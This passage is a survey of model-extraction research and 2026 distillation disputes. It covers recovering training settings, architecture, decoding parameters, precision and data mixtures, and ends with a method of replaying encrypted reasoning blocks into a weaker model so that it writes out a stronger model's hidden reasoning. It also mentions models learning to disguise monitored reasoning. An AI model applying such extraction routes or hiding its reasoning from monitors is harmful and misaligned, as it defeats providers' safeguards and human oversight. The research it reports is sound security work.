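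An owner who publishes weights can round them first. In the ridge example, rounding 4/3 to 1.33 moves the estimate of λ from 1 to 1.015, and rounding it to 1.3 moves it to 1.15. Rounding to one decimal place reduced the tested models' performance by less than 2%. How well rounding hid λ depended on the penalty. The least-squares formula divides by a · a. With a squared penalty, a · a is small when the weights are small, so small rounding errors produce large errors in the estimate of λ. LASSO, a regression method that penalises the absolute values of the weights, has penalty slopes of +1 or −1 however small the weights are. Its λ stayed recoverable to about one part in a thousand, even from weights rounded to one decimal place.

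### Guessing the architecture from the answers

An attacker can use machine learning to infer the number of layers or the type of optimiser (the rule that turns slopes into weight adjustments), which can't be found by solving an equation. In *Towards Reverse-Engineering Black-Box Neural Networks* (2017), Oh, Augustin and colleagues trained 10,000 classifiers of handwritten digits with varying designs, which took 40 days of processor time on a graphics card, and discarded the inaccurate ones. They then sent the same 100 images to 5,000 of the remaining models and trained another network, the metamodel, to predict a classifier's design from its answers. To examine a hidden model, the attacker sends it those 100 images and gives its answers to the metamodel.

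The metamodel predicted twelve attributes. In a second version, the training procedure also adjusted the query images to make the answers more revealing.

| Attribute | Chance | Ordinary images | Adjusted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max pooling (keeping only the largest value in each patch) | 50.0% | 94.9% | 99.5% |
| Activation function | 25.0% | 80.6% | 88.4% |
| Number of convolutional layers | 33.3% | 67.1% | 80.3% |
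| Optimiser | 33.3% | 71.8% | 79.3% |
| Batch size | 33.3% | 50.4% | 54.3% |
| Portion of the data used for training | 14.3% | 90.0% | 95.6% |
| Average of all twelve | 34.9% | 73.4% | 80.1% |

Researchers do not understand well why a digit classifier's outputs contain information about the optimiser used to train it. Oh and colleagues show that the outputs of models with certain attributes form clusters, but do not fully explain why.

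Returning less information helps defend against this attack. When the attacker sent ordinary images and received only the most likely digit, average accuracy fell to 39.5%, barely above chance, because good classifiers nearly all give the same correct digit. Returning only the least likely digit revealed more, and accuracy was 54.4%. Yet a label alone can be enough if the attacker designs the image. Oh and colleagues constructed an image that digit classifiers with max pooling tend to label "1" and those without it "0". From this single query, they correctly inferred the presence or absence of max pooling 94.8% of the time.

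All these hidden models came from the same collection as the metamodel's training examples. When Oh and colleagues trained the metamodel only on shallower networks and tested it on deeper ones, the version with adjusted images kept about four fifths of its advantage over chance. The attacker's own models must also have learned from the same data as the target, which is a harder condition to meet. *DREAM* (2023) points out that an outsider rarely has that data, and proposes a metamodel that works without it. *DREAM* (2024) describes the approach as training the attacker's models on data from several other sources and looking for features of their answers that stay the same across sources.

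Knowing the architecture makes later attacks somewhat easier. Oh and colleagues took 19 public image classifiers from five design families and correctly identified a hidden model's family 90.4% of the time with 100 queries. Adversarial examples built on other models from a mixture of families made the hidden model misclassify 82.2% of images. This rose to 85.7% when the examples were built on models from the predicted family, and to 100% when they were built with the hidden model's own weights. The small gain from knowing the family would be expected if different designs share most of their mistakes.

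### How a service picks its words

A language model produces probabilities, and a separate decoding algorithm uses them to choose each token. The algorithm may always take the most likely token or sample at random. Random sampling usually uses one or more of three settings. The temperature τ divides every logit before the softmax, so a value below 1 favours likely tokens. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens. Nucleus sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Top-k and nucleus sampling then scale up the remaining probabilities to sum to one.

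Naseh, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *Stealing the Decoding Algorithms of Language Models*, recover these settings by sending one prompt thousands of times and counting the next tokens. The attacker also needs the model's own probabilities, either from the interface or from a public copy of the base model. Suppose the model considers one token twice as likely as another, but the first turns up four times as often. Then

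τ = ln 2 / ln 4 = 0.5

Top-k and nucleus sampling do not affect this calculation, because they multiply both probabilities by the same factor. That factor can be used to estimate p. If the temperature is 1 and a token with probability 0.4 is sampled half the time, the tokens kept for sampling must have had a total probability of 0.4/0.5 = 0.8, so p is about 0.8. If every prompt yields exactly 40 different next tokens, k is 40.

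About 10,000 queries were enough to estimate the temperature. On GPT-3, the procedure estimated a true value of 0.7 as 0.701. Its estimates were less accurate when top-k and nucleus sampling operated together, and in one case it estimated a k of 40 as 35. The whole procedure cost between $0.80 and $40 on four versions of GPT-3. Naseh and colleagues compare this with the $63,000 that a hypothetical company would pay 20 people to rate 100 paragraphs from each of nine configurations, at $3.50 a rating.

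That comparison probably makes the attack look stronger than it is. The researchers attached their own decoders to the models and never attacked a company's product. Many interfaces also let customers choose the temperature, so the settings are secret only when a firm builds a product on somebody else's model and tunes the output. Such a firm can obscure its settings with little effect on the text. The defence that Naseh and colleagues propose shifted the estimates of τ and p by 0.1 on average. Ippolito, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Reverse-Engineering Decoding Strategies Given Blackbox Access to a Language Generation System*, also infer top-k and nucleus sampling from generated text, and note that knowing the decoding strategy is relevant to detecting machine-written text.

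### Numerical precision from twenty log-probabilities

Computers store numbers in formats of different precision. Near 1, neighbouring values are about 0.0000001 apart in the 32-bit format FP32 and 0.0078 apart in the 16-bit format BF16. Less precise formats make a model cheaper to run, and providers seldom disclose which they use. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2026) showed in *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs* that one answer with 20 log-probabilities reveals the format of the logits.

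Each log-probability is a logit minus a constant that is the same for all tokens. The logits' number format can represent only certain values, and subtracting the constant shifts the logits off those values. The attacker looks for the constant that, when added back, makes them all representable again. In one example with GPT-4o-style data formats, three log-probabilities are −1.0124, −2.3718 and −2.8288. Adding 3.1374 to each gives 2.125, 0.7656 and 0.3086. To within rounding, these are 17/8, 49/64 and 79/256, all of which BF16 can represent.

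The search is short because a 16-bit format has only 65,536 possible values. The attacker tries each as the first logit, computes the shift it implies, and checks whether the other 19 numbers also fall on the grid of values the format can represent. *precision extraction*, a longer account of the same work, estimates the odds of 20 BF16 values all fitting an 8-bit grid by accident at about one in 10³⁰. If no coarser format fits, the method reports FP32.

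| Models | Inferred format of the logits |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo | FP32 |
| GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4.1 nano | BF16 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | FP32 |

Zhang and colleagues could not check these findings against the providers' records. The FP32 results are less certain, since any 32-bit scaling of the logits before the softmax would hide a coarser grid. The format of the logits also does not establish which formats the other layers use. The researchers consider the leak minor. Its better use may be to help customers notice if a provider quietly switched to a lower-precision format.

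Adding a little random noise to the log-probabilities defeats the method, as does withholding them. According to *precision extraction*, the current frontier models of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic no longer return log-probabilities, but some other models still do. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) tested the endpoints on OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives access to many providers' models, and received log-probabilities from 164 of the 710 that responded. Most of the providers that returned log-probabilities returned 20.

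### Facts about a data set as a whole

Property inference means recovering a fact about the training set as a whole, such as the share of smokers among a hospital's patients. Membership inference means determining whether a given record was in the set. For property inference, the attacker usually trains some models on data with the property and others on data without it, then learns to tell their answers apart. This approach resembles the metamodel of Oh and colleagues, who cite a 2015 forerunner in which Ateniese and co-authors trained a decision tree over classifiers built from different data sets.

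Averaging a model's predictions can sometimes reveal a property of its training data. In the hospital's classifier, the slope of the loss with respect to the constant for cancer is the sum, over all training patients, of the predicted probability of cancer minus the actual outcome (1 or 0). If the hospital does not penalise the constants, this slope is zero at the minimum, so the average prediction for the training patients equals the share of them who developed cancer. A rival clinic with similar patients could submit its own patients' records and average the predicted probabilities to get a reasonable estimate of that share.

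For language models, the most precise result of this kind comes from the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Nearly all modern language models use byte-pair encoding, which starts from single bytes, finds the most frequent neighbouring pair in a body of text, merges that pair into a new token, and repeats. This produces an ordered list of merges, which even providers of closed models often publish so that customers can estimate what a query will cost. *Data Mixture Inference* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses the order of the merges to estimate the proportions of languages and code in the text the tokenizer was trained on.

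Suppose the text is a mix of English and code, with an unknown English share α, and the attacker has counted how often three pairs occur in samples of each.

| Pair | Per 1,000 characters of English | Per 1,000 characters of code |
|---|---|---|
| semicolon, line break | 1 | 20 |
| t, h | 30 | 5 |
| space, space | 2 | 18 |

If the tokenizer merged the semicolon pair first, that pair was more frequent in the mixture than "th", so α + 20(1 − α) ≥ 30α + 5(1 − α), which means α is at most 0.34. If it merged "th" next, ahead of the double space, then 30α + 5(1 − α) ≥ 2α + 18(1 − α), which means α is at least 0.32. Together, these two merges put the English share between 32% and 34%.

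Real merge lists contain tens of thousands of such steps. Hayase and colleagues recount the pairs after every merge and pass the inequalities to a linear program, which finds the proportions that violate them least. Some violations are unavoidable because the attacker's samples differ from the original text. On tokenizers they had trained on known mixtures of five languages, the typical error was about 0.02 percentage points. The typical error was more than one percentage point for mixtures of sources such as books, web pages and academic papers.

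The method estimated that GPT-2's tokenizer was trained on data that was 99% English. It estimated that the training data was 63% code for GPT-3.5's tokenizer, about 60% code for Claude's, and 39% non-English for GPT-4o's, with 68 languages each making up more than 0.1%. Llama 3's developers copied their tokenizer's first 100,000 merges from GPT-3.5's, and the method estimated that the 27,744 merges they added came from data that was 48% non-English.

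These proportions describe the tokenizer's training data, which may differ from the model's. Developers have a reason to keep the two similar, since a mismatch makes encoding the model's training text less efficient. *Data Mixture Inference* treats the tokenizer as an early sign of a developer's priorities, and suggests that an attacker could use the proportions to choose which kinds of text to try first in membership inference. A provider might avoid the leak by publishing the vocabulary without the merge order, but it would also have to shuffle the token numbers, which commonly follow the same order. *Train It and Forget It* (2025) examines ways of splitting text without the merge list.

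### How much carries over to large models

The equation for λ works poorly for large language models, because their builders usually stop training when the computing budget runs out, while the slopes are still some way from zero. If the remaining slopes are g, then b + λa = g, and the attacker's estimate is off by (a · g)/(a · a). In the ridge example, stopping at w = 1.2 instead of 4/3 would make λ look like 1.67 instead of 1. With many weights, the equations would be inconsistent, so the attacker could tell that the estimate was unreliable but not how to correct it. The attacker would also need the training data, which is the secret these builders guard most consistently.

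Oh and colleagues could train thousands of example models for their metamodel because each digit classifier took only five minutes. Nobody can do the same with language models, since a single one may cost tens of millions of dollars to train. An attacker could instead compare a hidden model with public ones, as Oh and colleagues did for image models, but would learn little about a design that no public model shares. An attacker with access to the hardware can also infer the architecture from signals such as timing.

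The measurements that work on production models yield isolated facts: the number format, the decoding settings, or the hidden dimension that Carlini and colleagues computed from logits. None of these would save a competitor much work, but knowing the data mixture might. Hayase and colleagues write that the mixture strongly affects the resulting model, and that choosing it takes extensive experiments that few organisations can afford. A competitor who inferred the proportions from a tokenizer could skip some of those experiments, but would still have to collect the text and find out whether the model was trained on the same proportions as the tokenizer.

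## Copying a model's behaviour by training on its outputs

Distillation trains a new model, the student, on the answers of an existing one, the teacher. It can give a competitor many of the teacher's abilities without its weights, settings or training data. Companies routinely distil their own models. In testimony to a US Senate committee, Toner (2026) gives the example of Google, which makes its fast, cheap Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models. Toner adds that academics commonly distil commercial models for research. In 2026, American companies and agencies accused Chinese developers of distilling models on a huge scale and against the owners' terms.

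### How a student learns from a teacher

Suppose a rival clinic wants to copy the hospital's classifier. The clinic chooses some inputs, either its own patients' records or invented ones, sends them to the query interface and stores the probabilities that come back. It then trains a student much as the hospital trained the original, except that the teacher's probabilities take the place of the patients' actual outcomes. The loss for each record is

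loss = −(p₁ ln q₁ + p₂ ln q₂ + p₃ ln q₃)

where the p's are the teacher's probabilities and the q's are the student's. For the patient in the earlier example, the teacher's answer was 0.786, 0.175 and 0.039. If the student's answer is 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the loss is 0.702. The loss can't fall below 0.621, which it reaches when the two answers are identical. Training tries to close the gap of 0.081, known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

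The clinic doesn't need to find out what happened to any patient, and it gets more information from each record than the hospital did. The hospital's file noted only that this patient stayed healthy, while the teacher's answer also puts her risk of cancer at more than four times her risk of diabetes. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean showed how much information such small probabilities can carry in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), the paper that gave the method its name. They trained a student on a teacher's answers about handwritten digits but left out every image of a 3. After they adjusted a single constant, the student recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set. It had apparently learned the shape of a 3 from the probabilities the teacher gave to "3" for images of other digits.

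Customers of a language model usually get only text. For a prompt x and a teacher's answer made of the tokens y₁ to yₙ, the student's loss is

loss = −[ln q(y₁ | x) + ln q(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + ln q(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)]

where each q is the probability the student gives to the teacher's next token after reading everything before it. If the student gives the three tokens of a short answer probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.1, they contribute 0.69, 0.22 and 2.30, so training mostly corrects the third. A sampled token is one random draw from the teacher's probabilities, and so reveals much less than the full list. Over many answers the draws average out, and the loss is again lowest when the student's probabilities match the teacher's.

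A student can match the teacher's accuracy, meaning how often it is right, and still have low fidelity, meaning how often it agrees with the teacher. Suppose the hospital's model and the clinic's are each right for 900 of 1,000 patients. They agree on all 1,000 if they make the same 100 mistakes, but on only 800 if they are wrong about different patients. A competitor with a product to sell cares about accuracy and would be happy to avoid the teacher's mistakes, while someone looking for inputs that fool the teacher needs fidelity. Distillation suits the competitor better, because even two students trained on the same answers will disagree on some inputs if their random starting weights differ.

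### From classifiers to chatbots

Early experiments showed that the inputs need not resemble the ones the teacher was built for. In *Knockoff Nets* (2018), Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz sent image classifiers ordinary photographs unrelated to their tasks and trained students on the answers. They made a reasonable copy of one commercial image service for about $30. In *Thieves on Sesame Street!* (2019), Krishna, Tomar and colleagues copied services built on BERT, a public language model from Google. Some of their queries were random strings of words. For a question-answering service, they took passages from Wikipedia and made up "questions" by picking words out of them. A student trained only on these questions and the service's answers scored 86.1 on a standard test, compared with 90.6 for the original.

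The student in that experiment, like the teacher, started from BERT, so it already had a good grasp of English and did not have to learn the language from nonsense. It needed only the last step of training, which the service's owner had added. Much of the later argument over distillation is about how much of a chatbot's ability comes from the teacher and how much the student already had.

A Stanford group made copying a chatbot look easy when it released Alpaca in March 2023. The group paid less than $500 to have an OpenAI model write 52,000 examples of instructions and responses, and less than $100 to train LLaMA 7B, a small model from Meta, on them. In a blind comparison, the group's own members preferred Alpaca's answer 90 times and the OpenAI model's 89 times.

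Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested this impression in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). They trained students of several sizes on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the students' answers as good as ChatGPT's or better. But more imitation data brought little or no improvement on tests of factual knowledge and programming. The students had picked up ChatGPT's confident tone and tidy layout, and raters who did not check the facts could not tell the difference. Starting from a larger base model helped much more than adding imitation data. However, when the researchers trained a student on ChatGPT's answers to one narrow kind of question, it did get much better at answering that kind.

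### Learning from worked solutions

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. A student model trained on these steps, which can run to several thousand tokens for a contest problem, gets a target at every step, including those where the teacher model goes back to correct an error. It would learn little about how to solve the problem from the final answer alone.

The Chinese company DeepSeek published the first large demonstration in January 2025, along with its reasoning model R1. DeepSeek trained six smaller models from other companies' open model families on about 800,000 samples, most of them R1's worked solutions. R1's licence lets anyone train other models on its outputs. The scores below are for AIME 2024, an American high-school mathematics contest with 30 questions.

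| Model | Training | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters | Distilled from R1 | 28.9% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | Distilled from R1 | 55.5% |
| Qwen, 32 billion | Distilled from R1 | 72.6% |
| Qwen, 32 billion | Reinforcement learning, no distillation | 47.0% |
| R1 | The teacher | 79.8% |

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems and becomes more likely to use the approaches that succeed. DeepSeek trained the 32-billion-parameter model this way for more than 10,000 steps, but it still performed much worse than the one trained on R1's solutions.

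Far fewer samples can be enough. For *s1: Simple test-time scaling* (2025), Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues collected 59,000 questions with worked solutions from a Google model, kept 1,000 that were hard, varied and well written, and trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on them. Training took 26 minutes on 16 graphics processors. The model solved 8 of the 30 contest questions before training and 15 after. In this range, the choice of samples mattered more than their number. Training on all 59,000 samples raised the score only to 16, while training on 1,000 chosen at random gave 11.

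Such a steep start suggests that the student already knew most of the mathematics. Muennighoff and colleagues favour this explanation. They think the base model had read a great deal of reasoning in its original training, and the thousand samples taught it to use that at length. An experiment by Li, Cao and colleagues, *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (2025), supports this explanation. Training on 17,000 samples raised the same Qwen model's score from 5 to 17 on a 30-question contest. (The s1 group measured a starting score three questions higher, which shows how coarse a test of this size is.) Using samples that ended in a wrong answer lowered accuracy by only 3.2 percentage points on average, while shuffling or deleting the steps lowered it much more, so the student seems to learn how to organise a long solution more than it learns facts.

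Larger datasets still help. *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) built a set of 1.2 million samples and used it to train a 7-billion-parameter model that beat DeepSeek's own distilled model of that size by 15 points on the following year's contest. Its best teacher scored lower than R1 on the usual tests, so a student does not necessarily need the strongest teacher available.

These experiments don't contradict the 2023 result, because they tested mathematics and code, where a targeted set of samples can cover much of the skill, and used base models that already knew the material. A developer without a strong base model would gain much less from the same samples.

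### The accusations of 2026

On 12 February 2026, OpenAI sent the US House Select Committee on China a memo accusing DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on the work of American laboratories and using new methods to avoid detection (Taipei Times, 2026, citing Bloomberg). According to passages of the memo published in The News International, accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had reached OpenAI's models through third-party routers that hid the origin of the requests, and employees had written code to collect outputs automatically. The reported passages give no figures for this activity.

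Eleven days later, Anthropic accused three companies of generating over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026).

| Company | Exchanges | What Anthropic says the company was after |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, rewording of politically sensitive answers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Agents, tool use, coding, computer vision |
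| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Agentic coding, tool use |

In the grading tasks, Claude scored answers against a rubric. A developer can use such scores as the reward in reinforcement learning, so the student improves without copying the teacher's text. Some of DeepSeek's and Moonshot's prompts tried to draw out Claude's reasoning. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, and says MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to Anthropic's new model within 24 hours of its release. Google also reported an attack in February, which Lawfare puts at 100,000 queries to Gemini.

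The US government made the same accusation in a White House memorandum in April. *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026) reports that in July Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused Moonshot of using Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's most powerful model, to build its new Kimi K3. On 8 September, the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). In it, the agencies say that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI took billions of tokens through millions of requests to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models from at least late 2024.

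The advisory describes several routes to the models. Some requests go directly to the developers' interfaces, and others through cloud companies that resell access. Aggregators, which offer many companies' models through one interface, automatically obscure details about the user. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that a grey market of proxies called "transfer stations" gets around the rules that bar customers in China, at a fraction of the official price. Companies also buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among their developers. When a provider blocks one route, software switches the traffic to another. Anthropic describes one proxy network that ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers.

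### How good the evidence is

The accusers hold nearly all the evidence. Anthropic says it attributed the campaigns with high confidence from network addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies. It says the metadata led to specific researchers at DeepSeek and matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Such records are the right kind of evidence for the claim, but Anthropic has not published them, so outsiders can't check them. Anthropic also has an interest in the outcome, because the three companies compete with it and the same post argues that the campaigns strengthen the case for chip export controls, which Anthropic has long supported.

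It is also hard to tell from the counts how much of the traffic was for training. The 16 million exchanges come to roughly 700 per account, which a programmer using an AI coding tool could easily reach. The advisory says that MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for internal software development. A company in China breaks Anthropic's access rules by doing this, but it is not distillation. Anthropic argues that the purpose was clear from the prompts, because they arrived in tens of thousands of near-identical variations aimed at one ability. This is persuasive for those prompts, but Anthropic does not say what share of the 16 million they made up.

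The advisory adds names and models, but less independent support than you might expect from three agencies. SecureWorld notes that the advisory relies on industry disclosures about the proxy networks, and the advisory repeats the detail about MiniMax's 24-hour switch. The agencies also say the Chinese government likely knew, but SecureWorld points out that they offer no direct evidence for this and present it as an inference.

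The section on DeepSeek in the advisory contains a clear error in its dates. According to that section, DeepSeek distilled twelve listed models "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train V3 and R1, which it built on V3. But DeepSeek released V3 on 26 December 2024 and R1 on 20 January 2025, and several of the listed models came out much later.

| Model on the list | Released |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 |
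| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22 May 2025 |
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 |

Nobody could have used any of these six to train the original R1 or V3, and the last three came out after any reasonable reading of "mid-2025". The list also includes "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", but OpenAI never sold models under those names. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3, since DeepSeek kept updating both through 2025. In that case the period is wrong, and the list provides little information about the January 2025 release that made DeepSeek famous. The list for Moonshot oddly includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI gives away under a licence that permits this sort of use.

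The agencies also call DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million for training V3 misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. DeepSeek did say in its technical report that the figure covered only the final training run and excluded earlier research and experiments, including those on data. People who quoted it as the whole cost of the model were wrong.

One piece of evidence comes from outside the accusing companies and agencies. Soon after Moonshot presented K3 on 16 July, a screenshot circulated in which the model called itself Claude. The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3* reports that Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the research organisation Redwood Research, then published a statistical analysis in which K3 identified itself as Claude in a significant share of its answers. Training on Claude's answers would explain this,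 but so would training on web pages, which now contain plenty of text by Claude. In either case, one would expect a careful developer to filter out such an obvious phrase. Claude's text therefore probably got into K3's training data, but the analysis does not show who collected it, how much there was or whether it came from Fable 5.

### How much distillation explains

The agencies call distillation the "critical core" of these companies' strategy, and Anthropic says that the companies' advances depend on it "in significant part", but neither measures its contribution. Researchers quoted in Shen (2026), *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*, objected that there was no evidence for the claims about K3, and some pointed to the model's technical innovations.

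DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens. The agencies speak of billions of distilled tokens, and even 15 billion would be only about 0.1% of that total. Distilled text therefore cannot have replaced the first and most expensive stage of training, in which a model reads most of its text. It could matter far more in the later stage, when a developer teaches a finished base model to reason, write code or use tools. The s1 group got a large gain from a thousand samples, and DeepSeek used a set of 800,000 for its distilled models. Moonshot's 3.4 million exchanges are over four times the size of that DeepSeek set, and the 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributes to DeepSeek are only about a fifth of its size.

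Fable 5's answers could have shaped only the last five weeks of work on K3, unless Moonshot had earlier access. Anthropic published Fable 5's system card on 9 June 2026, and K3 appeared on 16 July with 2.8 trillion parameters. Five weeks is long enough to fine-tune a model but much too short to build one that size from scratch. Distillation probably saved these companies time and money on particular skills, but it does not explain how they got base models good enough to benefit from it.

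The Chinese embassy called the White House's claims "pure slander", according to PC Gamer, and The Insider reports that Beijing had earlier dismissed similar complaints as baseless. DeepSeek did not immediately answer Reuters's questions about the OpenAI memo. In its paper on R1, which *Nature* published in 2025, it had written that V3's training data came from web pages, that some of these contained answers written by OpenAI's models, and that it had not deliberately added synthetic data from OpenAI in the last phase of that training. In written testimony to the House committee, Mahmood nevertheless describes R1 as the product of the first highly publicised distillation attack.

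Critics of the American companies reply that the accusers also built their models from other people's work without asking. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries, and the *New York Times* has been suing OpenAI over its articles since 2023. The companies answer that training on published text is fair use. In the authors' case, the judge accepted that argument for the training itself but not for keeping the pirated copies. The accusers' conduct has no bearing on whether Moonshot distilled Claude, but it weakens their moral claim against companies that train on their models' outputs, because they themselves trained on web text over its publishers' objections.

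### Contracts, trade secrets and sanctions

The clearest rules against unauthorised distillation are contractual. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms forbid customers to use outputs to develop competing models. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had accused the three companies of having "violated corporate law", but in the passage it quotes, Anthropic alleges only a breach of its terms of service and regional restrictions. A contract binds only those who agree to it. The only party may be a proxy operator who gave false account details, and someone who later receives a file of saved answers is not bound. Even if the breach were clear, an American company would have to collect damages from a firm in China.

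Copyright gives a model's developer little protection against this kind of copying. OpenAI's terms assign any rights in an answer to the customer who asked for it, and the US Copyright Office considers text written entirely by a machine ineligible for copyright.

Trade secret law might offer more, though how courts would apply it to distillation is unsettled. The federal statute forbids acquiring a secret by improper means, which include misrepresentation but not reverse engineering. Studying the answers from an honestly opened account looks like reverse engineering, but that description fits less well when a company opens thousands of accounts under false names. The provider would still have to explain what the secret was, given that it sells the answers to anyone who pays. It might rely on *Compulife v. Newman*, a 2020 American appeals court decision. A software company's rivals had used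 a program to collect more than 43 million insurance quotes from a website where anyone could ask for one. The court held that even though individual quotes were public, taking enough of them could amount to taking the secret database behind them. Distillation differs because a model is not a stored list of answers, and a student trained on a few million of them does not contain the teacher's weights.

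US government action in 2026 has so far consisted mainly of warnings. The April memorandum, NSTM-4, is addressed to federal agencies, according to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum*. It commits the government to sharing intelligence with American AI companies and, according to The Next Web, to exploring ways of holding the perpetrators accountable. Lawfare's commentators doubted that this would deter anyone. The September advisory recommends that providers verify accounts more strictly, share information and quietly give worse answers to suspected distillers, but does not require them to. The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, a bill that passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee on 22 April, would introduce real penalties if enacted. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* explains that it would require the government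 to assess extraction attacks, publish a list of those responsible and authorise sanctions against them.

The government already has a stronger tool in the Entity List, which cuts foreign companies off from American technology unless they obtain a licence. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that an interagency panel approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms, but that the administration held back to avoid friction with Beijing. The stated reason for the proposed listing was help to China's military and intelligence services, not distillation, according to *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China's military and intelligence* (Collins, 2026). In November 2026 the Commerce Department listed a Singapore unit of Alibaba, citing the risk that advanced chips would reach unauthorised users, which Alibaba denied,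 according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe* (Eastland and Diaz).

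## Extracting hidden reasoning and hidden instructions

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer show customers the full reasoning that a model writes before its answer, and provide at most a summary. Businesses that build products on these models often hide the system prompt, which contains their instructions to the model and comes before the user's first message. The model has to read both texts to produce its answer, so anyone who can query it can try to make it repeat them.

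### Why providers hide the reasoning

Worked solutions make valuable training data. The s1 group nearly doubled a model's score on contest mathematics by training it on a thousand of them. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz et al., 2026) cites an experiment in copying a model without its original reasoning. The experimenters collected GPT-5.4 mini's answers and reasoning summaries for 10,000 prompts, then trained a separate model to write plausible reasoning to fit them. A student model trained on this substitute reasoning scored 76.0% on a mathematics test, against 68.4% for one trained on the answers alone. If invented reasoning also helps a copier, hiding the real reasoning gives only partial protection.

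Providers also hide reasoning for safety. Developers train models to keep dangerous information out of their answers, but they have a reason not to train the reasoning the same way. A model penalised for what it writes there may learn to disguise its reasoning, which the developer could then no longer use to monitor it. The hidden reasoning can therefore contain dangerous information that the answer leaves out. When Panfilov and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.8 a question about car theft, the answer contained only advice for manufacturers, while the hidden reasoning discussed the weaknesses that thieves exploit. OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026) reports that OpenAI also worries that a student model could acquire its teacher's skill at cyberattacks without the teacher's safeguards.

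### A block that customers hold but cannot read

A language model has no memory between requests, so it must receive the full conversation again with each new message, along with its earlier reasoning if it needs to build on that reasoning. Providers could store the reasoning on their own servers, but several store nothing. Instead, they encrypt the reasoning, send it to the customer's software, and have the software return it with the next request.

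The blocks use authenticated encryption, which hides a message from anyone without the secret key and exposes any attempt to alter it. The protection against alteration comes from a tag attached to the block:

tag = MAC(key, header, encrypted reasoning)

MAC stands for message authentication code, a function that nobody can compute without the key. The header is unencrypted and can contain details such as the name of the model. When the customer sends a block back, the provider recomputes the tag from what it received. If the customer has changed even one character, the two tags differ and the provider can reject the block.

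A matching tag proves that the provider made the block, but not that the block belongs to the customer who sent it or to the conversation it arrived in, because neither appears in the formula. The cryptographer Matthew Green showed in May 2026 that customers could replay blocks out of order and in new sessions. In early July, Panfilov and colleagues found that blocks also worked across accounts and models, apparently because each provider used a single key for all of them. Every Claude model they tested could read the other Claude models' blocks, except Fable 5's, which only Fable 5 could read. The Gemini models could all read one another's blocks, and the GPT-5.6 models could read blocks from earlier GPT models.

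Providers guard their best models most heavily. They train them to refuse requests for their hidden reasoning, and they filter inputs and outputs. Cheaper models from the same provider often had weaker training of this kind. The researchers took encrypted blocks that Opus 4.8 had produced, sent them to the small model Haiku 4.5, and got Haiku to write out their contents. Anthropic's own system decrypted the blocks for Haiku, as it was designed to, so the researchers did not have to break the cipher. Cryptographers call a component that decrypts messages for an attacker a decryption oracle.

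One fixed instruction was enough to decode all the Claude blocks in the main test. GPT-5.6 Luna, the least capable GPT model that could read the blocks of all earlier ones, required several approaches and repeated attempts. At Haiku's standard prices, decoding 10,000 blocks of 12,000 tokens each would cost about $720. The provider would also have trouble noticing the attack, because the expensive model receives only ordinary questions. An attacker who found blocks that other people had published would not need to query that model at all.

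### Checking the recovered text

A language model asked to copy a text may shorten it or invent parts of it, and the researchers had no original to check the copy against. They did know the original's length, because providers charge for hidden reasoning by the token and report the number of tokens. They gave each model 120 programming problems from the contest site Codeforces, decoded the blocks, and counted the tokens in the recovered text. For most problems, this count was close to the reported one.

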